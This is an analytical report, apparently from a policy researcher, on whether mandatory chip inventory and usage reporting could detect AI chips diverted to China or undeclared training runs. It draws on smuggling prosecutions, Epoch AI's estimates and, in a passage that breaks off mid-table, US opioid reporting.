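# Can mandatory inventory and usage reporting detect diverted AI chips and undeclared training?

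## What is chip diversion, and what would it mean for a report to detect it?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or B200. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI chips, mainly to keep them from China. Smugglers have got around the restrictions by diversion, which means moving a controlled good from its declared buyer, place or use to a forbidden one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that diverted chips with the combined computing capacity of 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025.

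Governments are considering requiring companies to report on their chips, and have already imposed some such requirements. An inventory report lists the chips a company made, sold, received, holds or scrapped. A usage report describes what computing work ran on the chips, and for whom. Either report can be completely accurate and still give no sign of a violation. To see why, it helps to know how a chip gets from its designer to the building where it is used.

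### The route of one chip

Nvidia designs chips but outsources the manufacturing. According to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), TSMC and Samsung produce the silicon wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the finished product. Most of this happens in Asia, so a chip designed in the United States may never enter the country.

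The chip then goes to what NVIDIA calls a direct customer, which may be a server maker, a distributor, a system integrator, a cloud company or an AI developer. If a large cloud company buys the chip and installs it in its own building, the chain ends there. Many chips change hands more times. The table follows one such chip and lists the paperwork that each handover would normally leave.

| Custody passes from | to | Usual record |
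|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Packaging and assembly contractor | Wafer order, shipping document, count of working units after testing |
| Assembly contractor | Server maker | Designer's invoice, serial numbers |
| Server maker | Distributor | Server invoice, customs declaration if the server crosses a border |
| Distributor | Reseller | Invoice, perhaps a statement naming the final user |
| Reseller | Data centre operator or its tenant | Delivery and installation address |
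| First owner | Later buyer or scrap dealer | Often only the owner's own books |

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as saying that each transaction along this route creates an opportunity for smuggling. The records also become less reliable as the chip travels. At the top of the table, a few very large firms bill one another for exact quantities. Further down, the goods are servers or whole racks, the firms are smaller and more numerous, and sellers get much of their information about buyers from the buyers themselves.

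The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lists the information a careful seller should collect. The list includes the customer's role in the deal, the end user's name and address, where the items will be installed, where the parent company is headquartered, and whether the customer plans to use the items, stock them, resell them or rent out computing time. BIS also suggests getting a written attestation from the data centre that it has the power and cooling to run the servers. Almost all of this information is reported by the customer, which is presumably why the guidance also recommends site visits or independent auditors.

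These records are spread across a dozen companies, and nobody has to combine them. Several proposals would change that with a chip registry, a central record of individual chips and their successive holders. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a registry in which holders must report when they possess, transfer or decommission a chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that if a chip goes missing, the latest holder on record is liable. That gives each holder a reason to register the next sale, and some reason to ask who the buyer is.

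### What the US rules forbid

An exporter sending a controlled chip to a restricted country or customer needs a licence from BIS for that transaction. The rules cover exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", which BIS defines as a change in end use or end user, so someone can break the rules without moving the chip.

The US government introduced the first broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, mainly targeting China. A year later it extended them to more chip models, more countries, and companies anywhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. In April 2025 it added the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier rules. It has since licensed some sales to China, including sales of the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the latest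 change, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers diversion risks, but excludes US-headquartered companies if the seller meets certain reporting requirements. It also restricts renting computing power to Chinese companies.

To find violations, BIS uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures and end-use checks. In an end-use check, officials visit a site to confirm that exported goods are at the declared location and that the owner uses them as declared. BIS has few staff for these visits. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts BIS's total budget at $191 million and estimates that the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double BIS's annual enforcement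 spending.

### Three different violations

In physical diversion, the familiar kind, a company buys servers for a data centre in, say, Malaysia and ships them on to China. CNAS reports that smugglers work through shell companies abroad and relabel shipments as tea or toys. Some set up real cloud companies as fronts, which can order in bulk and divert only part of what they buy.

With remote access, the chips stay in Malaysia and a Chinese company rents them over the internet. Until last month this was generally legal, so long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent had its headquarters in China (Grunewald, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, 2026). Under the November rule, the chips' supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide such customers with a "significant" amount of computing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU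 Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A data centre that later crosses the threshold with chips it already has also needs a licence.

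An undeclared training run is a different kind of violation, and it exists only where a law or treaty requires developers to declare large runs. A run's size is usually measured by its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The developer may own every chip lawfully and keep them all at the registered address, but hide what they are used for, such as a frontier training run, which trains a model near the largest scale of its time.

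An inventory report can directly help detect physical diversion, because diversion changes the number of chips on the site. When the violation happens through remote access, the report remains accurate, since an owner who reports 5,000 chips in Malaysia still has them there. The report can then only narrow the search. For example, an operator with only 300 H100s cannot cross the threshold unless it links up with other sites. Inventory reports are similarly limited in detecting undeclared training. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the number of days gives a ceiling on the FLOP a company could have used, but doesn't show what it used them for. Even that ceiling is unreliable if some chips are unreported. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out that a developer could add older, unregistered hardware to registered chips to push a run over a legal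 threshold without the regulator's knowledge.

Only a usage report, then, could provide the relevant facts about remote access and undeclared training. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users, so whether a customer complies may depend on the job, even when the chips are the same. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) also treats the location of chips, the identity of their users and the purpose of the computing as separate things to verify.

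Usage reports are harder to check after the fact than chip inventories, because an inspector can still count chips a year later, but a finished computation leaves nothing to count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares a light and a heavy version of usage reporting. In the light version, a data centre records whether each job was training or inference (running a finished model), which model and project it was for, and how large it was. An operator could probably fake such a log, because nobody runs the work again to check it. The heavy version is a transcript of everything an inspector would need to repeat the training, including the data, settings, random seeds and intermediate copies of the model. It is much harder to fake, but it requires the company to hand over, or at least preserve, its most valuable secrets.

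### Four measures of detection

"Would reporting detect smuggling?" sounds like a yes-or-no question, but a system can succeed or fail in at least four ways.

Detection probability is the chance that someone notices a given violation within a stated time. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear plants for signs of diversion to weapons, sets its targets as a required probability of detecting the loss of a fixed amount of material within a fixed period. Size and period both matter because small losses spread over months are harder to notice than one large loss. Nobody knows the present detection probability for chips, because undetected cases can't be counted. Epoch AI had to assume a rate, with a median of 25% and a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

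Delay is the time between the violation and its discovery. Nuclear inspectors judge it against the time a state would need to turn stolen material into bomb components, which is seven to ten days for plutonium metal and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors would have no such grace period with chips, which are useful from the day someone plugs them in. Late discovery still has some value because, as Epoch AI notes, catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments.

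A false alarm is a flag against a company that has broken no rule. A flag may be proof of a violation or only a lead, which is of little use unless someone has time to investigate it. Avellar argues that verification should go together with follow-up investigation, and that enforcement should come only once a violation is confirmed.

A test can catch most diverters even when most of the companies it flags are honest. Suppose 1,000 companies file yearly inventory reports and ten of them have diverted chips. The regulator compares each report with the site's electricity use and flags every company that draws too little power for the chips it claims. The test flags nine of the ten diverters, a detection probability of 90%. It also flags 198 of the 990 honest companies, or one in five, because their servers were idle or still in their boxes. Of the 207 flagged companies, only nine, or one in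 23, have diverted chips.

Suppose the regulator can visit 50 sites a year. Inspecting every flagged company would take more than four years, and in the first year inspectors would reach on average only about two of the ten diverters (50 × 9/207 ≈ 2.2). A given diverter therefore has a 90% chance of being flagged, but only about a 22% chance of being flagged and then inspected within a year. The flags still help, since 50 visits to companies picked at random would find half a diverter on average. But quoting the 90% alone would give a very misleading picture of how well the system works.

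### Why the report alone detects nothing

Take two companies that each buy 1,000 chips. One installs them all and reports 1,000. The other sends 400 to China and also reports 1,000, since there is no reason to confess. The two forms are identical. If the regulator believed beforehand that one such company in a hundred was a smuggler, it should believe exactly the same after reading the form. In the language of probability, the odds that a company is guilty change only by the ratio

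P(this report | smuggler) ÷ P(this report | honest company),

and when both would file the same report the ratio is 1.

To detect diversion, the regulator has to compare the company's report with a source that depends on what happened *after* the purchase and that the smuggler does not control, such as an on-site count, a power bill or a signal from the chip itself. The supplier's sales records can't separate the two companies, because both bought 1,000 chips and the records also show 1,000 for each. The report is still useful because it commits the company to a number that the regulator can check against the other source.

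A smuggler who expects inspectors to compare particular records will prepare for that comparison. The IAEA's list of concealment methods in nuclear plants applies to chips with little change. An operator can understate how many chips it received, which the supplier's records would contradict, or overstate how many it scrapped, which inspectors should check with the scrap dealer. It can borrow chips from another site during an inspection, which works only if inspectors neither check serial numbers nor count both sites at once. It can also replace missing chips with dummies, so inspectors have to switch the machines on as well as count them.

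The Megaspeed case shows how comparing two chip counts can suggest diversion without proving it. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese firms, including Alibaba. By Grunewald's account, it reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 raised suspicion, though neither number would have done so by itself. Nvidia later said that visits to further Megaspeed warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of the chips, without saying how many it found there, and Megaspeed denies any smuggling. But two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia told officials it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. On the public evidence, the gap remains a strong lead.

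## How have diverted AI chips been found so far?

Nvidia's count at Megaspeed produced only a lead. More detailed evidence about diverted chips comes from criminal cases, mostly in the United States, where prosecutors have used text messages, bank transfers and warehouse video. The table lists the main cases, and its last column separates guilty pleas from charges, which are only accusations.

| Case | Dates and quantity | Route | Papers or claims shown to the seller | How it came to light | Pleas and charges |
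|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global (Operation Gatekeeper) | October 2024 to May 2025; at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including failed attempts | United States to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | False end user in Thailand | First lead unclear; BIS stopped a shipment in February 2025 | Both pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Gong and Yuan (Operation Gatekeeper) | Quantity unclear | US warehouses to China and Hong Kong | Straw buyers, supposedly in the US or in countries that needed no licence | Apparently a logistics worker's tip | Both charged, late 2025 |
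| Supermicro-linked | 2024 to 2025; about $2.5 billion of servers sold to the middleman | United States, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | False records naming the middleman as end user; false leases | First lead unclear; the maker had already held shipments and run audits | Sun pleaded guilty, October 2026; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
| Janford Realtor | October 2024 to January 2025; 400 A100s, plus two exports that failed | Malaysia and Thailand | Front company as buyer; the supplier allegedly took part | First lead unclear; officials stopped the last two exports | Four charged, November 2025 |
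| Zheng, Kelly and English | 2023 to 2024; orders for 750 and 500 servers, both failed | Thailand (planned) | Signed certificates naming Thai companies | Seller's questions and the chip maker's check preceded the first order's collapse | Three charged, March 2026 |
| Lui (EarthMade) | 2023 to 2024; over $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | False documents naming permitted users | First lead unclear; an associate told a Malaysian official about one shipment | Charged, September 2026 |
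| Taiwan B300 case | 130 servers, of which 74 reached China | Indonesia; Japan and Hong Kong; direct | Fake websites and false information | First lead unclear; Supermicro says it cooperated | Nine charged, August 2026 |

### The Supermicro-linked case

The largest case involves Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant. Its chief executive said the three had deceived the company, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

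The fullest official account is the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which they call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. False records at Supermicro listed Company-1 as the end user.

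Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers this way in 2024 and 2025, but how much of that reached China is less certain. The prosecutors give a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million of servers went there. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, the indictment also alleges that "most of the servers" ordered at the defendants' direction ended up in China.

Those weeks matter because new US restrictions were due to start on 13 May. In *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, Gerut (2026) reports that Liaw sent text messages urging a Company-1 executive to hurry before that date. Spread evenly over two years, $2.5 billion comes to about $24 million a week. If the $510 million went out over three weeks, that was $170 million a week, about seven times as fast. Supermicro's sales ledger should have shown much of that surge.

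Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, and as Company-1's purchases grew, they put holds on shipments and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data centre space. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Supermicro's own staff for an audit in 2024.

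A stricter audit followed in August 2025. Prosecutors say that by then the real servers were in China and the defendants had filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working replicas in Supermicro boxes. The auditors recorded 2,107 units in three warehouses. Gerut also reports an allegation that Supermicro's compliance worker was off site during the audit, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 paid for.

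In December 2025 the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, did its own inspection. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas by moving labels and serial number stickers onto them, and a warehouse camera recorded them. Sun then answered the federal officer's questions under a false identity. It is unclear whether the officer believed him, because the Justice Department says only that the defendants staged the replicas "in an attempt to pass" the inspection, and prosecutors filed charges three months later. The August audit is therefore better evidence that replicas can defeat a count.

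Apparently neither check included switching on a few machines, which would have exposed the replicas. Asking why a company that had spent billions on servers still had thousands of them in storage might also have exposed them. Because both checks relied on the same warehouses and some of the same boxes, a clean result in the second would have added little evidence to the first.

Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Sun's sentencing is due in September 2027 and Liaw's next court date is in May 2027. Liaw denies the charges, which remain unproven.

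### Operation Gatekeeper and copied serial numbers

The network in Operation Gatekeeper was smaller and worked largely from inside the United States. In October 2025, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 of the chips as having reached China.

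According to The Wire China, Hsu agreed in one order to buy 300 baseboards carrying 2,400 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo for $55.6 million. He told Lenovo that the end user was an AI firm in Thailand. They split the order into three, starting with 32 boards, or 256 chips. In February 2025, BIS agents seized chips that Hsu tried to export through Atlanta. He then switched to a network of warehouses around New York, and the conduct in his case continued until May.

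Prosecutors charged two more men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Gong's workers allegedly removed Nvidia's labels in US warehouses and replaced them with labels from a made-up company, "SANDKYAN", while the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped organise inspectors for the relabelled goods and agreed that the inspectors should be told not to mention China.

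A search of export declarations for AI chips would not have found such a shipment. The discovery seems to have come from someone who saw the goods. Morgan Lewis' *China-Linked AI Chip Smuggling Network* (2025) quotes Mike Huneke, a partner at the law firm, on what appears to be the same case. He says an employee of a US logistics company spoke up, which allowed the government to place an undercover agent in the warehouse to watch the unpacking.

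Inspectors can look for false labels by comparing the serial numbers on site with the maker's list of what it sold, but smugglers can copy serial numbers too. Gregory Allen, of the Washington think tank CSIS, described duplicated serial numbers in testimony to the House Science Committee in 2025. A copied number passes this check because the number is real and the buyer did receive the unit it belongs to. Searching a central registry for duplicates helps only if both the copy and the original appear in it, and nobody registers a smuggled chip in China.

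### Sellers who asked questions, and sellers who allegedly took part

A seller's own checks can work. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, supposedly acting for a Thai company, ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained a controlled chip, from a Californian hardware company for about $170 million. He signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and later paid over $20 million in advance. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* reports that the deal then fell through.

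During the compliance review, English asked the seller to copy two associates, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, on the emails. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was based in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the thread. In February 2024 the chipmaker tried but could not verify the Thai end user, and the sale never went through. English allegedly tried again that April with a different Thai company and another signed certificate, but failed again.

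A conversation the buyer had not prepared for and a search for a customer whom nobody could find exposed the problem, which the certificates had not revealed. Prosecutors brought charges only in March 2026, two years after the first order fell through. If a seller that rejects a buyer doesn't warn its competitors or the government, the buyer can try the next seller under a new name.

Suppliers may not question a suspicious buyer if they are part of the scheme, as the Janford case illustrates. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the accused bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never took part in a property deal. They allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Officials stopped two further exports, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and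 one of 50 separate H200s. An estate agency buying AI chips ought to worry any supplier, but the supplier here was Brian Raymond, one of the accused. He owned a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's chips, as Fortune (2025) reports.

Taiwanese prosecutors make a similar accusation against people much closer to Nvidia. In August 2026 they charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two people from Supermicro, over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 50 of the servers reached China through Indonesia, 16 went there directly and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan. The prosecutors call the Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips.

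According to the prosecutors in that case, company staff have to visit the customer before selling more than eight high-end AI servers. The Japanese consignment contained exactly eight, so it didn't require a visit. This may be a coincidence, but any fixed threshold gives smugglers a reason to keep their orders just small enough to avoid the check. A visit is also less useful if a manager who can release the goods wants the sale to go ahead.

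In the most recent US case, the Department of Justice announced in October the arrest of Greg Lui, owner of the Californian reseller EarthMade, for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). According to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026), EarthMade received over $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies within ten months. Shipping companies have little use for AI servers, so the payments were a warning sign that did not appear in the customs papers. In one deal, 27 servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and an associate later told a Malaysian official that they had gone on to a buyer in China.

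Less is publicly known about other cases. Giga.law's *Chinese Nationals in California Charged with Illegally Shipping AI Chips* reports that US prosecutors charged two people in California with shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China between October 2022 and July 2025. Singapore has charged four people and four companies over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. The charges are for fraud and money laundering, according to Hsiao's *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (2026).

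### Estimating what nobody caught

Epoch AI's median estimate of the AI computing capacity smuggled into China, including undetected smuggling, is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China at the end of 2025. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are not included.

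The estimate combines two models. The diversion model starts from chips leaving legal channels. Epoch AI listed twelve public cases, involving about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for allegations that might be wrong and for cases that nobody had found. In simplified form:

total smuggled = (alleged diversion × share of it that is real) ÷ share of smuggling detected.

A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on the last term. The Supermicro-linked case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents in the list. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of those servers reached China, which gives a midpoint of about 106,000. For Megaspeed, listed at 111,000, it assumes anything from none to all, which gives a midpoint of about 55,000. The other ten cases add 28,000, bringing the total to about 190,000. Epoch AI's median discount of 20% for inaccurate reporting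 reduces this to roughly 152,000. The table divides this figure by different detection shares.

| Assumed share of smuggling detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,520,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full diversion model, which repeatedly samples all the uncertain inputs at random, gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection share, from 10% to 80%, covers nearly all of that range.

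There is little direct evidence for the share of diverted chips that is detected, and Epoch AI is not quite consistent about it. Its main text gives a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives a median of 24.5% and a range of 10% to 60%. Using the footnote's upper limit would raise the low end of the rough calculation from 190,000 to 250,000 and leave the high end unchanged. Detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud influenced Epoch AI's estimate. The comparison is reasonable, since all three involve businesses that falsify records. But tax authorities can audit people at random to learn how much they normally miss, and Epoch AI had no such survey of AI chips to draw on.

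Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine tenths of the H100-equivalents on the list. Without them, the public allegations would total about 28,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of the 660,000 median. A single new case can therefore raise the detected share from a few percent to a large fraction, so a figure calculated between such discoveries would mean very little.

Epoch AI's resale model starts with the sellers in China and multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, it uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors and a range of 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. It then adds chips that buyers import without going through a vendor, assuming that about 82% of chips pass through the market. The result is a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

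In principle the two models measure the same thing, because every smuggled chip has to leave legal channels and reach a buyer. Their rough agreement is encouraging, but they aren't fully independent, since five cases appear in both lists. The *Financial Times* reported that over $1 billion of chips reached the Chinese market between April and July 2025, and some of these may be the Supermicro servers, counted when they reached buyers rather than when they left legal channels.

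Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, which pulls their averages above their medians. Averaging draws brings some of that tail into the middle, which raises the combined median.

Two earlier estimates were lower. One, by CNAS, covered 2024. For the other, Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, extended CNAS's work to 2025. The table shows the central figures from Epoch AI's comparison.

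| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | – | 169,000 |
| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years, H100-equivalents | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The gap between the estimates is smaller in number of chips than in computing capacity, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer chips. It puts H100s and H200s at about 83% of smuggled chips in 2024, compared with CNAS's 67%, and assumes that by 2025 about half the chips were from the even faster Blackwell generation. The estimates' ranges overlap heavily. CNAS's range for 2024 is 17,000 to 772,000 chips, and ChinaTalk's range for both years is 194,000 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

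The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took the structure of its resale model, and several of its numbers, from CNAS. The estimates are good evidence that smuggling has been large relative to China's own supply, but they are much too imprecise for a regulator to tell whether a new reporting rule had cut smuggling by, say, a third.

### Nvidia's position

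Nvidia has maintained that it had seen no evidence of diversion, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said so in May 2025. Hsu's guilty plea covers exports between October 2024 and May 2025, so at least some diversion was under way at the time. If the Supermicro allegations are true, more than half a billion dollars' worth of servers went to China within a few weeks of Huang's remark.

The statement may still have been sincere. Nvidia sells mostly to server makers and distributors, and Hsu's order went to Lenovo, so Nvidia's own checks would not have revealed much. The statement was therefore weak evidence that diversion was rare.

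The position is harder to defend now that Taiwanese prosecutors have charged an Nvidia manager. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations. It has also reportedly tightened its checks on AI servers (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*). On 30 November 2026 the company announced a new compliance officer who will report to Huang and the board, according to EconoTimes.

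### Tips, audits, journalism and routine reports

For most cases in the table, the public accounts don't reveal what first alerted the authorities, and prosecutors often have good reason to protect an informant or intelligence source. So nobody can use these cases to calculate what share of discoveries comes from tips, and the cases where the first alert is known may not be typical.

The Gatekeeper tip came from someone who handled the goods and could see past Gong's alleged method, which was designed to make the papers look ordinary. Large schemes need many such people, any of whom might talk. Sun allegedly planned for about 100 workers to set up the replicas for the August 2025 audit, along with forklift operators and a shuttle bus.

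Audits have a mixed record. The seller's review and the chip maker's search for the Thai customer apparently stopped English's order before any server left. The checkers in that case were free to follow up anything that looked strange. The 2024 and 2025 audits of Company-1, however, allegedly cleared a customer that was sending most of its servers to China. People with an interest in those sales had allegedly helped choose one auditor and prepared what later auditors would see.

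Journalists have been best at finding the market for diverted chips in China. Selling restricted chips is not illegal there, so vendors can advertise, and reporters can approach them as easily as customers can. Epoch AI cites a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found over 70 distributors and an August *New York Times* investigation that found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. However, reporters can rarely trace the chips back to the company they were diverted from, and they have to rely on sellers for the quantities. One broker described a $120 million order of 2,400 chips that was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia, and Epoch AI still counts those chips as diverted.

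More recent reporting has looked at ownership. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation from November, which found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had acquired advanced chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. An inventory report that lists only the address of a chip's holder would not show the Chinese ownership.

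Discovery has usually been slow. Lui was indicted in September 2026 over alleged shipments in 2023 and 2024. The two Californians had allegedly been exporting for nearly three years before their arrest. Investigators may have known about these schemes well before they filed charges, so the delay in discovery was probably shorter. But by the time of an indictment, the buyer may have been using the chips for years.

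None of these public accounts describes an investigation that began with a routine report. This is weak evidence against reporting, because hardly anyone had to file regular inventories of AI chips in those years. Voluntary disclosure has not made up for the lack of required reports. Gerut recounts that Supermicro pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran, and that the Treasury Department said the company had not voluntarily disclosed the violation.

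Ordinary business records did contain warning signs, however. In fiscal 2024 Company-1 was already Supermicro's 11th largest customer, with $99.7 million in purchases, and it went on to buy many times that amount without the data centres to use what it bought. Janford was an estate agency with no property business, and EarthMade's money came from shipping firms. Supermicro's compliance team held shipments because of the growth in Company-1's purchases, but prosecutors say two senior colleagues then worked to get them released.

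## Why did mandatory drug reporting miss the large opioid diversions?

The history of opioids is a better test of mandatory reporting than the AI chip cases. Since the late 1970s, US manufacturers and wholesalers have had to report their sales of opioids, which are addictive painkillers such as oxycodone and hydrocodone, to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The DEA also investigates the diversion of legally made drugs into the illegal market.

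Mandatory reporting did not prevent the opioid epidemic. More than 300,000 Americans had died of opioid overdoses since 2000, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019). Heroin and illegally made fentanyl caused many of those deaths, but nearly 80% of the people who began abusing illicit opioids in the 2000s had started with a prescription opioid. The inspector general concluded that the DEA had been slow to respond and had not fully used its data.

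### How the reporting system works

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 created a "closed system of distribution", in which a controlled drug may pass only between people and companies registered with the DEA until it reaches a patient. Only about 1,400 of the roughly 1.7 million registrants are manufacturers and distributors, and nearly all the rest are doctors, dentists, pharmacies and the like. The DEA inspects manufacturers and distributors before registering them, but it rarely inspects doctors or pharmacies first. It relies on those applicants to disclose any past misconduct, and only two of its field divisions routinely investigated new pharmacies.

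The DEA also sets annual caps on how much the industry may make of the most tightly controlled drugs, those in Schedules I and II. It raised the cap for oxycodone from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013 and did not cut it substantially until 2017. A national cap does not show where the pills go, but the DEA had approved the growth in supply in advance.

Manufacturers and distributors report their stocks, purchases and sales to a database called ARCOS, the Automated Reports and Consolidated Orders System. *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), a report by the House Energy and Commerce Committee's majority staff on opioid shipments to West Virginia, puts the volume at about 90 million transactions a year.

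A separate rule covers suspicious orders, meaning those of unusual size, pattern or frequency. Manufacturers and distributors must have a system for spotting these orders. When they find one, they must tell the local DEA office and refuse to fill it.

| Record | Who supplies it | How often | Who could see the pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Everyone who handles the drugs professionally | On application and renewal | DEA |
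| Production quota | DEA, using estimates from the Food and Drug Administration | Yearly | Anyone, for the national totals |
| ARCOS | About 1,100 manufacturers and distributors | Monthly or quarterly | DEA; each company knew only its own sales |
| Suspicious order reports | About 1,400 manufacturers and distributors | On discovery | In practice, nobody |
| Prescription records | Pharmacies, to state databases | Varies by state | The state; DEA access depends on state law |

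The last row matters because most of this diversion happened after the pills reached the pharmacy. A registered wholesaler sold them to a registered pharmacy, which gave them to people with prescriptions. Some prescriptions were forged, and others came from "pill mills", clinics that supply large amounts of controlled drugs without a medical reason. An auditor who compared the wholesaler's purchases with its sales and stock would have found no pills missing. The only sign in ARCOS was that a pharmacy bought far more than its location could explain.

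Investigators needed the state prescription databases to see what a pharmacy did with its pills. Some states gave the DEA access if it had an open investigation, while others required a subpoena or a search warrant. Vermont did not let law enforcement see the data at all.

### One pharmacy in Kermit

Over two years, distributors sent nearly nine million opioid pills to one pharmacy, Sav-Rite No. 1, in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of 406 people. That is about 30 pills a day for every resident. The pharmacy's main supplier in 2006 and 2007 was apparently McKesson, which together with Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen controls about 85% of the US drug supply.

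The House committee compared Sav-Rite's deliveries with those of four Rite Aid pharmacies in the same postal area. The totals cover different periods, so the last column of the table gives yearly averages.

| Pharmacy and supplier | Period | Hydrocodone and oxycodone doses | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sav-Rite No. 1, all suppliers | 2006–2012 | Over 13 million | 1.86 million |
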